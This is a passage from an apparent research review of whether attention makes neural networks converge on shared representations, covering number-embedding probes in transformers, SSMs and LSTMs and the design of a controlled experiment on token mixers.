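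The two studies are compatible because models may share features, here dimensions for animals or food, while each family arranges its inputs differently, as with Pythia and Mamba. Mahner and colleagues found that dimensions specific to one model contribute about as much to its similarity matrix as universal ones do. CKA can therefore distinguish families that share many concepts.

Models with different architectures can also behave similarly when trained on the same data. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested how well models recognise objects from fragments of an image. Among models trained only on ImageNet-1k, convolutional networks were right 32.5% of the time and ViTs 31.2%, which is not a significant difference.

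Even with the data fixed, a ViT and a ResNet differ in much more than attention. The MetaFormer design narrows the gap. As *DualFormer* (2026) describes it, each block first computes

$$X'=X+\mathrm{TokenMixer}(\mathrm{Norm}(X)),$$

and then applies a feed-forward step to each token. The token mixer can be attention, convolution or something else, while the residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward step stay in place. One member of the family, ConvFormer, uses convolution. Another, CAFormer, uses convolution in its early stages and attention in the deeper ones. Comparing their representations after identical training would come much closer to testing attention than comparing a ViT with a ResNet does.

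### Indirect evidence from brains

Neuroscientists have also asked which properties of a vision model help it match brain responses. Conwell and colleagues published a large comparison in 2024. Mahner and colleagues took most of their models from it and cite it among studies finding that training data and objective often matter more than architecture. Ciernik and colleagues single out its finding on training data.

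Matching a brain is only indirect evidence about whether models match each other. Suppose a brain region responds to both animals and food. A model that represents only animals and one that represents only food could each predict part of the region's response equally well, despite having nothing in common.

Brain scores may also be insensitive to the parts of a representation that depend most on architecture. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found that the dimensions that best match the human brain are those that diverse networks share. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. If attention mainly affects the remaining dimensions, it would barely change a network's brain score.

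This kind of evidence is even less useful for language. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-imaging studies, and nearly all the language models in them are transformers.

Architecture seems to affect how quickly vision models come to match the brain. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports that convolutional networks match brain responses better early in training and when data is scarce, and that a small ViT needs many more training steps to reach the same level. This fits Raghu and colleagues' finding that large ViTs have to learn locality from data. If similarity between vision models develops in the same way, attention would slow convergence at first, contrary to the idea that attention speeds it up.

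## What happens when the data are fixed and only the architecture changes?

Researchers can fairly easily vary only the architecture of a language model, because networks of very different designs can all learn to predict the next token of the same text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and three recurrent models on one corpus and compared how they represent the numbers from 0 to 999.

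Each model trained for one pass over a sample of educational web text, nominally 10 billion tokens long. Most of the models had slightly more than 300 million parameters. Fu and colleagues used the Llama 3 tokenizer, which has a separate token for each whole number from 0 to 999. Each of these numbers $n$ therefore has a single vector $e(n)$, with 1,024 entries, in a model's embedding table. The model uses this vector both to represent the number in its input and to score it as a candidate for the next token.

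### Waves in the embedding table

Fu and colleagues put the 1,000 vectors in numerical order and looked for repeating patterns with the discrete Fourier transform,

$$F_\nu=\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}e(n)\exp(-2\pi i\nu n),$$

where $N$ is 1,000. The power $\lVert F_\nu\rVert^2$ is large when some part of the embedding rises and falls once every $1/\nu$ numbers. A peak at $\nu=0.1$ means that something in the vectors repeats every ten numbers, so that 3, 13 and 23 have something in common.

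All the models had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. So did every published model the researchers checked, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, the SSM Falcon-Mamba, and the word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The same peaks also appeared without any model, in a count of how often each number occurs in the corpus, so the shared peaks alone may not be evidence of convergence.

A likely reason is that writers prefer round numbers. Suppose multiples of ten occur twice as often as other numbers. The resulting bump in the counts every ten numbers is enough to produce peaks at periods 10, 5 and 2. A model that has learned only how common each number is will have all three peaks, even though it can't distinguish numbers ending in 3 from numbers ending in 7.

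A more demanding test is whether a simple classifier can work out a number's remainder from its vector. The remainder modulo 10 is the last digit, and the remainder modulo 2 separates odd from even. Fu and colleagues used a linear probe, which scores each possible remainder by a weighted sum of the vector's entries and picks the highest. They measured its success by Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{a-1/T}{1-1/T},$$

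where $a$ is the accuracy and $T$ the number of possible remainders. Guessing is right half the time modulo 2 but only a tenth of the time modulo 10, and kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. A kappa of 85.4 modulo 10 corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%.

Fu and colleagues tested the probe on numbers left out of its training. This is essential because, with 900 training numbers and 1,024 entries per vector, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. When they call the remainders linearly separable, they are reporting that a rule learned from 900 numbers carries over to the other 100.

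### Why a strong wave is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove that peaks don't guarantee a good probe. Their proof uses a made-up embedding with a single entry per number:

$$e(n)=A\,(n \bmod T)+B\,\lfloor n/T\rfloor.$$

With $T=10$, the first term depends on the last digit and the second on the digits before it. For example, the number 47 is at $7A+4B$.

In their illustration, $A$ is 5. If $B$ is 0.03, the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so nine cuts along the line sort all 1,000 numbers correctly by last digit.

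If $B$ is 31, the number 7 is still at 35, but 17 is at 66. The numbers between them are 11, 8, 12, 9, 13, 14, 15, 16 and 20, one for each of the other last digits. A linear probe with ten classes can divide a line into at most ten intervals, and any long interval contains every last digit about equally often, so the probe's accuracy is about 11% at best, barely above chance.

Yet the total power at period 10 and its harmonics, $\Phi_{10}$, is the same in both cases. It equals $N$ times the variance of the ten groups' average positions, and neighbouring averages are 5 apart whatever $B$ is. $B$ only affects how spread out the members of each group are. $\Phi_{10}$ doesn't depend on that spread, but a probe can separate the groups only if they are far apart relative to it. Even with $B=31$, the power at $\nu=0.1$ is about 2.6 times that of the neighbouring frequencies, so a plot would still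 show a peak.

The theorem also states that no linear probe can beat chance if $\Phi_T$ is zero. This is true of probes fitted by logistic regression, which the paper used, but not of every linear rule. For example, if three even numbers are represented by the values −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers by 1, 1 and −2, both groups average zero, so there is no power at period 2. A threshold at 0 still classifies four of the six correctly.

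### Three architectures and two optimizers

Two of the recurrent models, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, had results close to the transformer's. Like the original Mamba, they have attention only in the broad sense. Fu and colleagues trained each architecture with two optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the step for each weight separately, while the newer Muon updates each weight matrix as a unit. The table gives kappa for remainders modulo 10.

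| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

Attention has no general advantage in this comparison. The transformer leads by about eight points with Muon, but with AdamW it trails Mamba-2 by eight and leads Gated DeltaNet by only 2.4. Changing the transformer's optimizer moves its score by 13.3 points, more than the gap between any two of these architectures under the same optimizer.

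In the Muon runs, Muon updated only the matrices inside the layers. AdamW still updated the embedding table, at the same learning rate as in the AdamW runs. Switching to Muon must therefore have changed the number vectors indirectly, through the rest of the network.

The transformer and Gated DeltaNet differ in little besides attention. Both have 12 layers, vectors of 1,024 entries, and the same kind of feed-forward network and normalisation, but Gated DeltaNet adds a short convolution and lacks the transformer's position codes. Mamba-2 differs more from the transformer, with 28 layers and no separate feed-forward networks.

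Fu and colleagues used the same learning rates for all three architectures, which may suit some better than others. They don't report how much kappa varies between copies of one architecture trained from different seeds, so a gap of one or two points means little. They also don't report how well each model predicts text, so the models may not be equally capable.

The gaps may also be temporary. Kappa modulo 10 was at least 99.4 in all eight published models that the researchers probed, including 99.9 for Mamba-2.8B and 100 for Falcon-Mamba-7B. The smallest, GPT-2, has 124 million parameters and reached 99.9, so the models in the experiment probably needed more training rather than more parameters. If so, architecture affects how quickly a model learns to separate numbers by last digit, but not whether it eventually does.

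### Why the LSTM failed

The remaining model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997. With 12 layers and AdamW, its kappa was near zero for every remainder, although its power at period 10 was higher than the transformer's. Among numbers with the same last digit, its vectors varied far more in some directions than in others, and this variation obscured the wave. The LSTM has no attention, so attention is not the only source of such strong anisotropy.

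The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the plain counts. Fu and colleagues infer that the LSTM's embeddings contain little information about numbers beyond how common they are. Even a network that ignored context could learn these frequencies, since giving common numbers higher scores improves its predictions.

Adding residual connections to the LSTM raised its kappa to 85 modulo 2 and 39 modulo 10. The plain version therefore failed partly for some reason other than its lack of attention. Engineers already knew that deep LSTMs without residual connections are hard to train. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that such LSTMs worked well with up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight. In the speech recognition tests of *Residual LSTM* (2017), a plain LSTM made more errors with ten layers than with three, while one with residual connections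 made fewer.

Excessive depth can't be the whole explanation, because a four-layer LSTM without residual connections also failed. But this test doesn't support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that the problem is architecture and not capacity, because removing layers can't show that the network was large enough. The 12-layer LSTM had only 101 million parameters outside its embedding table, compared with the transformer's 189 million, and four such layers have about 34 million.

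Even with residual connections, the LSTM scored far below the transformer's 72.1 under AdamW. It had no feed-forward networks or normalisation, and Fu and colleagues trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Any of these could contribute to the remaining gap. The missing feed-forward networks are a less likely cause, since Mamba-2 has no separate ones either and reached 80.1. Mamba-2 also has no softmax attention, so a model doesn't need it to close the gap.

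### Changing the text instead of the model

Fu and colleagues also kept the transformer and Muon fixed and changed what the model could learn from.

| Change | Kappa modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| None (context of 1,024 tokens) | 85.4 |
| Context windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Context windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Context windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| At most 8 numbers in each text segment | 77.2 |
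| At most 2 numbers in each text segment | 53.0 |
| At most 1 number in each text segment | 45.0 |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies kept | Near 0 |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 survived every change, as expected if they come from frequencies alone, but kappa fell every time. Taking runs of numbers from other documents keeps the sequences realistic but separates them from their contexts. For instance, "about" probably comes before 50 more often than before 47, and the swap destroys such links. The steep fall to 28.8 fits the theory that representations reflect which words occur together. Word2vec, which has no attention, reached 29.3 on the same corpus.

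The results for the two-token window suggest that varying the context window does not test attention, even though a shorter window leaves fewer tokens to attend to. Each window works like a separate document, so the model predicts only the second token, using only the first. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and attention mixes nothing. The transformer still reached 40.6, almost half the full score. This was higher than word2vec's score, and the difference must come from something other than attention, such as the feed-forward layers or the training objective.

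Raising kappa from 40.6 to 85.4 takes more context, and a model needs some token mixer to bring that context in, though not necessarily attention. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model, scored 77.8 with the full context, more than the transformer did with 64 tokens. The window limits mainly test the effect of how much information is available. To find out whether attention makes better use of that information, the researchers would have to impose the same windows on the recurrent models, but they limited only the transformer.

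Short windows also leave fewer tokens to predict (only half of them in windows of two), which may by itself lower the score. The limits on numbers have a similar problem, because Fu and colleagues imposed them by dividing the text into segments and blocking attention between them. Allowing only one number per segment therefore also cuts off many of the surrounding words, and some of the fall to 45.0 may come from losing those words rather than the other numbers.

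### What kappa leaves out

A low kappa doesn't prove that the information is absent. The original transformer scored 85.4 modulo 10 but only 63.5 modulo 5, even though a number's last digit determines its remainder modulo 5. Converting the ten-class probe's answers to remainders modulo 5 would give a kappa of at least 84. The five-class probe does worse because it must group numbers ending in 3 with those ending in 8, and other groups may lie between them.

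Input embeddings are also poor evidence of attention's direct effects. The model looks them up before any layer runs, so attention can shape them only through training.

Fu and colleagues probed the middle layers of published models, using numbers of up to six digits, which take two or three tokens. Probes on the last token's vector predicted the number's remainder modulo 1,000 with a kappa of 92.1 for Llama-3-8B and 98.7 for Mamba-2.8B. The researchers argue that a model must carry information between tokens to do this. But Llama 3 splits digits into groups of three from the left, so the last token of 123456 is 456, which already gives the remainder modulo 1,000. Remainders modulo 7 depend on the whole number, and every model was close to chance on them.

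The largest limitation for the PRH is that kappa scores each model separately, so two models could both score 100 even if one placed 47 nearest to 37 and 57 and the other placed it nearest to 46 and 48. According to its project page, *Convergent Evolution* addresses a different question from the PRH, namely whether models with similar representations of numbers have learned the same functional structure. The answer given there is "Often, no."

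In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared number embeddings across eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They measured how well the similarities between numbers in one model matched those in another. Numbers consistently matched better than a random sample of 1,000 other tokens. But all eight models are transformers, so the result can't show whether a model without attention would have matched as well.

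Štefánik and colleagues also found that the eight models agree perfectly on their 63 strongest frequencies, but they chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement. The plain counts in the study by Fu and colleagues show that some shared frequencies can come from the text alone. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that one transformer, OLMo 2 32B, deviates from the usual wave structure.

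### When transformers fail to converge

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch only on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, both optimizers produced the same peaks and near-perfect kappas modulo 2, 5 and 10. The tokenizer splits these numbers into groups of three digits, so adding 700 and 500 within a group leaves 200 and a carry. The model therefore has to learn addition modulo 1,000, which favours vectors that encode the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. In a similar experiment with numbers written in base 15, the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 became separable.

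When every number and sum fit into one token, no sum wrapped around. The peaks then varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and kappa stayed near chance. These transformers had the same attention mechanism, data and objective but did not converge on one representation, so sharing attention is not sufficient for convergence when the task leaves the representation open.

A task that does constrain the representation can bring different architectures together. In the small modular addition networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied, three designs began with a disc and the fourth with a doughnut, but when the networks had two or three layers, the later layers of all four tended towards a circle, the shape of the correct answers. (The three disc-forming designs sometimes kept a disc.)

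Some differences due to attention remained even there. Gradient symmetry, a measure from *The Clock and the Pizza*, compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with constant and learned attention were 0.78 apart on this measure, compared with 1.24 for learned attention and the doughnut design. The networks with constant and learned attention had looked almost identical when the researchers compared which inputs activated each neuron most. Networks can therefore have representations with nearly the same shape and still differ in how their outputs depend on them.

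## What experiment would isolate attention's contribution?

Fu and colleagues changed only the architecture in their main comparison, but they scored each model separately, and a test of convergence has to compare models in pairs. It also has to vary the training data and the objective, because the effect of a token mixer (the part of a network that moves information between tokens) may depend on both.

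### The models to train

The experiment could compare the five mixers below, which range from softmax attention to plain averaging. In each, the output for token $i$ is a weighted sum over token $i$ and the tokens before it.

| Token mixer | Weight of token $j$ in the output for token $i$ | Do the weights depend on the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | $\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})$, divided by the sum of these terms | Yes |
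| Linear attention | $q_i\cdot k_j$ | Yes |
| SSM (Mamba-2) | $q_i\cdot k_j$, times a decay set by the tokens in between | Yes |
| Convolution | $w_{i-j}$, learned for each distance | No |
| Fixed pooling | $1/i$ | No |

Comparing softmax attention with linear attention tests the effect of the softmax. Comparing the SSM with the convolution tests whether the weights on earlier tokens need to depend on the text, provided the convolution can reach as far back as the SSM. Fixed pooling tests averaging alone, since the model cannot learn which tokens to weight more heavily.

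Researchers could remove duplicates from a large corpus and randomly divide its documents into two halves. Two models would then train on the same half or on different halves. One training objective could be next-token prediction, and the other could be contrastive, with the model learning to tell whether two passages come from the same document. Both objectives suit models that read from left to right, whereas filling in masked words would require rebuilding the SSM to read in both directions.

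Five mixers, two halves, two objectives and three seeds make 60 models and 1,770 pairs. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, puts the time needed to train a billion parameters on a trillion tokens at about 5,200 hours on an H200 chip. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens each, the 60 models would take about 41,000 hours if all the mixers were equally fast. One of that study's largest runs took about as much compute and cost roughly $100,000.

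Experiments at this scale need repeated seeds. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that changing the random initialization or the data order can shift benchmark accuracy by 2% to 4%. The 1,770 model pairs are not independent, because each model appears in 59 of them, so error bars should come from resampling whole models rather than pairs.

### What has to stay the same

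All the models need the same tokenizer, residual connections, normalisation and depth. Some other parts are harder to match.

Mamba has a short convolution that a standard transformer lacks. In Part 4.1, removing it from Mamba-2 lowered performance to the level of gated linear attention (GLA), a simpler recurrent mixer. Allen-Zhu therefore tested "Canon layers", which can add the same kind of local mixing to any architecture:

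$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{m=0}^{3}w_m\odot h_{t-m}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector of token $t$, and the learned weights $w_m$ scale each entry separately. In Part 4.2, an improved Gated DeltaNet scored up to 1.1 points higher than an improved GLA on average across 13 benchmarks. With Canon layers in both, the gap was at most 0.3 points and their training losses were nearly equal. Much of the apparent benefit of a more elaborate mixer came from mixing neighbouring tokens, so either all the models or none should have a short convolution.

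An experiment cannot hold both the parameter count and the feed-forward layers fixed across all five mixers, because fixed pooling needs no query or key matrices. Allen-Zhu kept the size of each block equal, so feed-forward layers hold about 81% of a block's parameters in the largest transformers but 54% in the recurrent models of the same size. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, instead kept the number of layers and the width fixed and let the parameter counts differ. The safest course is to run the most important comparison both ways.

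Position encoding raises a similar problem. Many transformers encode position by rotating queries and keys, but convolutions and fixed pooling don't have queries or keys. Adding a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings before the first layer would work for all five mixers.

Equal tuning means searching equally thoroughly for each mixer's best learning rate, not giving them all the same one. Allen-Zhu searched a wide range of rates, then trained each design at its best two or three.

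The experiment should also control the order of the training data. Allen-Zhu's GLA and Gated DeltaNet models received the same batches in the same order, and even the small rises and falls in their losses lined up. If models with different mixers share a data order but copies with different seeds do not, the shared order could hide part of the mixer's effect. Data order should therefore be the same within every compared pair or different within every pair.

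### Equal training and equal loss

Researchers need to compare models both after equal training and at equal loss, because attention might make models more alike only by making them better. Suppose that, after 100 billion tokens, two transformers' representations have a similarity of 0.50 and those of two state-space models (SSMs) have 0.44. If the SSMs need 130 billion tokens to reach the transformers' loss and then also score 0.50, attention has only sped up learning. If they still score 0.44, attention has an effect that the loss doesn't capture.

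The difference can be large. Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid 7B, which closely follows the transformer Olmo 3 7B but uses Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of its layers. It reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens.

Matching models by loss requires checkpoints from different points in training, but an ordinary mid-training checkpoint is a poor substitute for a finished model because its learning rate is still high. In their smaller experiments, Merrill and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero at five points in each run and resumed training after each of the first four, so every run produced five finished models. With these checkpoints, researchers could plot similarity against loss for each pair of mixers and compare the curves.

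For the weakest mixers, the curves may barely overlap. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained a model whose mixing weights were random and fixed. Its perplexity on educational web text was about 59, compared with 21 for a standard transformer. A fair comparison would have to use a transformer with similar perplexity, from early in training, and the PRH predicts little agreement between models that weak.

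Models with the same average loss can also differ in what they predict well. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares Olmo 3, a transformer, with Olmo Hybrid. The hybrid's average advantage in log-probability was 0.038 on content words such as nouns and 0.024 on function words, and it nearly vanished at the end of long repeated phrases. A hybrid checkpoint with the same average loss as the transformer would therefore probably be better at content words and worse at copying. Researchers could match the models' loss separately on repeated and new text and check whether the results agree.

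### What to measure

The main local score should be mutual k-NN, and the main global score should be CKA, with and without whitening. Both should be calibrated against shuffled inputs. Comparing layers at fixed relative depths would avoid the dispute over how to calibrate the best match between layers. Matching features from sparse autoencoders would show whether two models with different neighbours still represent the same things. Each model should contribute the same number of autoencoders, because more candidates produce closer matches.

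The test texts should come from neither half of the corpus and should end in different words. Some should be long enough to require retrieval. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu placed five people's birth years among 500 unrelated tokens and asked models for one of the years. Recurrent models did worse on this task than transformers of the same size, though many matched or beat the transformers on standard benchmarks.

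Each mixer needs its own untrained baseline and seed baseline. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz included randomly initialised models when they measured mutual k-NN between Pythia and Mamba. The untrained score is a useful reference point, but it should not be subtracted from the trained score, because training can replace the initial similarity with another kind.

### An invented example

The scores below are invented values for the average calibrated mutual k-NN between two models at equal loss. The only mixers are softmax attention and an SSM. "Same" means the two models share a mixer but have different seeds.

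| Mixer | Data | Same objective | Different objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Same | Disjoint | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Different | Same | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Different | Disjoint | 0.42 | 0.22 |

Changing the objective always lowers the score by 0.20. Changing the mixer lowers it by 0.04 when the data are the same and by 0.12 when they are disjoint, an average of 0.08. Changing the data lowers it by 0.06 when the mixer is the same and by 0.14 when it differs, an average of 0.10.

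The mixer and the data interact, because changing both lowers the score by more than the sum of their separate effects:

$$(0.60-0.42)-(0.60-0.56)-(0.60-0.54)=0.08.$$

In this hypothetical case, training on the same text hides most of the mixer's effect. Someone comparing a transformer with an SSM on one corpus would find a drop of 0.04 and conclude that attention hardly matters. That conclusion would be wrong for models from different companies, which train on different data. The Pythia and Mamba comparisons that found similar features all used models trained on the same corpus, so they could not have detected an interaction between the mixer and the training data.

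### What each claim about attention predicts

The table above combines pairs of transformers with pairs of SSMs, but researchers have to separate the two kinds of pair to test claims about attention itself. These scores are also invented. They are for models with equal loss and the same data and objective, and they assume that untrained models score 0.05.

| Possible truth | Two transformers | Two SSMs | One of each |
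|---|---|---|---|
| Attention is necessary | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Attention helps models learn a shared structure | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Attention imposes its own geometry | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Every mixer imposes its own geometry | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| The mixer makes no difference | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Two transformers are more alike than a transformer and an SSM in every row but the last. That result alone would therefore be weak evidence about attention, so the experiment must also compare two SSMs. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested two Pythia models but only one Mamba, and Gabriel and colleagues included only one Mamba among their five models.

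The claim that attention is necessary for convergence has a narrow and a broad version. If softmax attention is necessary, only the transformers, and none of the four other mixers, should rise above the untrained baseline as the models become larger and better. If any mixing that depends on the text is enough, only the convolution and fixed pooling should stay at the baseline.

If attention strengthens convergence, two transformers should have more similar representations than two state-space models (SSMs), at least after equal training. If attention does this only by speeding up learning, the difference should vanish at equal loss. If it helps models learn a shared structure in ways the loss doesn't capture, the difference should remain, and the similarity between a transformer and an SSM should be about halfway between that of the other two pairs. If the mixed pair scores below both, that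 would suggest that part of the transformers' similarity comes from their design and not from the world.

If attention makes no difference, all three kinds of pair should score the same at equal loss. A statistically insignificant difference wouldn't prove that they do, because a small experiment can miss a real effect. Researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is small enough to ignore, say 0.02, and train with enough random seeds to rule out anything larger.

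The fourth row doesn't fit any of these claims. In that row, attention is no better than an SSM at making models alike, but models are still more alike when they share a mixer. This would weaken the evidence for the PRH nearly as much as if attention itself made models more alike, because nearly all the large models in the original comparisons share the same mixer.

Agreement between images and text needs a separate test that varies whether each model has attention. Let $s_{11}$ be the agreement score when both the vision and the language model have attention, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the scores when only one does, and $s_{00}$ the score when neither does. If attention only improves each model separately, its two effects should roughly add up, so $s_{11}-s_{10}-s_{01}+s_{00}$ should be near zero. If attention gives images and text a common format, this quantity should be clearly positive.

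### Changing attention directly

Researchers can also keep the transformer and alter its attention, for example by varying how many layers use it. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with six kinds of linear mixer. The models used softmax attention in 0%, 4%, 8%, 14% or 25% of their layers, and the baseline was a full transformer. Language modelling performance stayed about the same across these proportions, but recall improved with more softmax attention.

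These models are well suited to testing representations because their share of attention varies while their average skill barely changes. If attention imposes a geometry, similarity to an independently trained transformer should rise steadily with the share of attention. If retrieval matters instead, similarity should rise with recall, mainly on texts that require it. If similarity stayed flat, that wouldn't prove that attention has no effect of its own, because layers trained together can compensate for one another, as the Mamba layers in Jamba2 may do.

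Another way is to freeze attention patterns partway through training. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) did this halfway through training for the quarter of heads whose patterns varied least between texts. They replaced the attention weights in each of these heads with an approximation of the head's average pattern and left the values trainable. Perplexity rose by only 0.77% in a model with 124 million parameters.

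The heads that were frozen are the least informative ones for a study of convergence, because they already spread their attention widely and fixing them changes little. Choosing heads at random nearly doubled the increase in perplexity, and freezing the most variable heads would be a stronger test still. The frozen and unfrozen versions of a model also share half their training, so they will resemble each other regardless of attention's effect. It would be better to freeze heads in two independently trained models and measure whether those two become more or less alike than their unfrozen versions.

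Dong, Noci and colleagues altered attention from the start of training. In one design, they froze the query and key matrices at their random initial values, so attention still depended on the text, but training could not directly change how the model compared tokens. Another design used fixed random mixing of tokens, which also removed the dependence on the text.

| Model | Perplexity on web text | Retrieval accuracy |
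|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 21 | 100% |
| Random queries and keys | 24 | 97% |
| Fixed random mixing | 59 | 11% |

If two models with random query and key matrices were as similar to each other as two standard transformers are, learned queries and keys could not be the source of the similarity. This comparison is fairly clean because the two kinds of model differ little in perplexity. Each model would need its own random matrices, because sharing them could create similarity.

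The most direct test of averaging is to force it. During training, researchers could blend each head's weights $A$ with uniform weights $U$:

$$A'=(1-\lambda)A+\lambda U.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.57, 0.22 and 0.22. If averaging makes transformers alike, as Usama and Chang propose, similarity should rise with $\lambda$ even among models with the same loss. Their evidence was correlational, whereas this experiment sets how diffuse attention is directly.

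### Why converting a transformer doesn't settle the matter

Training an SSM from scratch is expensive, so engineers often convert a trained transformer instead. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) cites several such projects, including *The Mamba in the Llama*. Engineers can do this by distillation, in which the new model (the student) learns to imitate the old one (the teacher). The resulting SSM performs much like a transformer, which may look like proof that attention is unnecessary for similar representations.

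But distillation passes the teacher's representations to the student. If the student has to reproduce the teacher's internal vectors, similarity is the training objective. A student that keeps the teacher's embeddings or feed-forward layers inherits some of its geometry. Even a student that learns only from the teacher's predictions gets more information than the text contains. After "The animal looked like a", the text has one next word, perhaps "dog". The teacher might assign a probability of 0.6 to "dog", 0.2 to "wolf" and almost nothing to "sofa". From these probabilities, the student can learn that dogs are closer to wolves than to sofas. Li, Vu and colleagues list distillation as one way to make representations similar on purpose.

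A successful conversion shows that an SSM can hold representations like a transformer's, but the PRH is about what models learn independently. Allen-Zhu makes the same distinction about architectures in general, arguing that it is easy to show a solution exists and that what matters is whether a model can learn it.

A converted model could still be useful if researchers continued training it on plain text without the teacher. If its representations moved towards those of SSMs trained from scratch and away from its teacher's, that would suggest that the mixer steers representations towards a distinct geometry. If they stayed close to the teacher's, either the mixer has no such effect or earlier training had left the model too hard to change for the effect to show.

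### Which parts of the experiment already exist

Several sets of models swap mixers under closely matched training.

| Models | Token mixers | Parameters | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues | Softmax attention, Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2, hybrids | 60 million to 1 billion | One run per design and size |
| Allen-Zhu, Part 4.2 | Softmax attention, GLA, Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 | 1.3 to 8 billion | No repeated seeds; only the transformers' weights are public |
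| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Softmax attention, six linear mixers, hybrids | 340 million and 1.3 billion | No mixer with fixed weights |
| Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention* | Softmax attention, a linear approximation of it, fixed patterns, no mixing | 70 to 500 million | No SSM |

All the models within each set learn next-token prediction from the same corpus, so they cover only the part of the experiment where data and objective are the same. Dong, Noci and colleagues come closest to varying the data, since they trained each of their model designs once on Wikipedia and once on educational web text.

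The models of Xue and colleagues are valuable because they include language models that mix tokens with fixed weights, which a test of the broad sense of attention requires. Those models kept over 92% of the standard transformer's average accuracy on seven language tests, but this overstates how well they did, because guessing already scores about 40%. Models with no mixing performed near chance.

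Merrill and colleagues' largest small-scale models include two that are nearly equal in skill. At 1 billion parameters, the transformer scored 0.682 bits per byte on test text and the pure Gated DeltaNet scored 0.677 (lower is better). Mamba-2 did worse, at 0.72. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo pair is less suitable for testing whether attention is necessary, because a quarter of the hybrid's layers still use it. NVIDIA has released a transformer, a hybrid and a pure Mamba-2, but Li and Merrill point out that the transformer and the hybrid also differ in normalisation, position codes and activation functions.

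A pilot study could use little compute. Three mixers, two disjoint corpora and two seeds make 12 models, enough for a first estimate of how mixer and data interact. If each model had 190 million parameters and trained for the longest duration that Merrill and colleagues used at that size, the total would be about 360 GPU-hours at Allen-Zhu's rate. The real figure would be higher because small models use the chips less efficiently.
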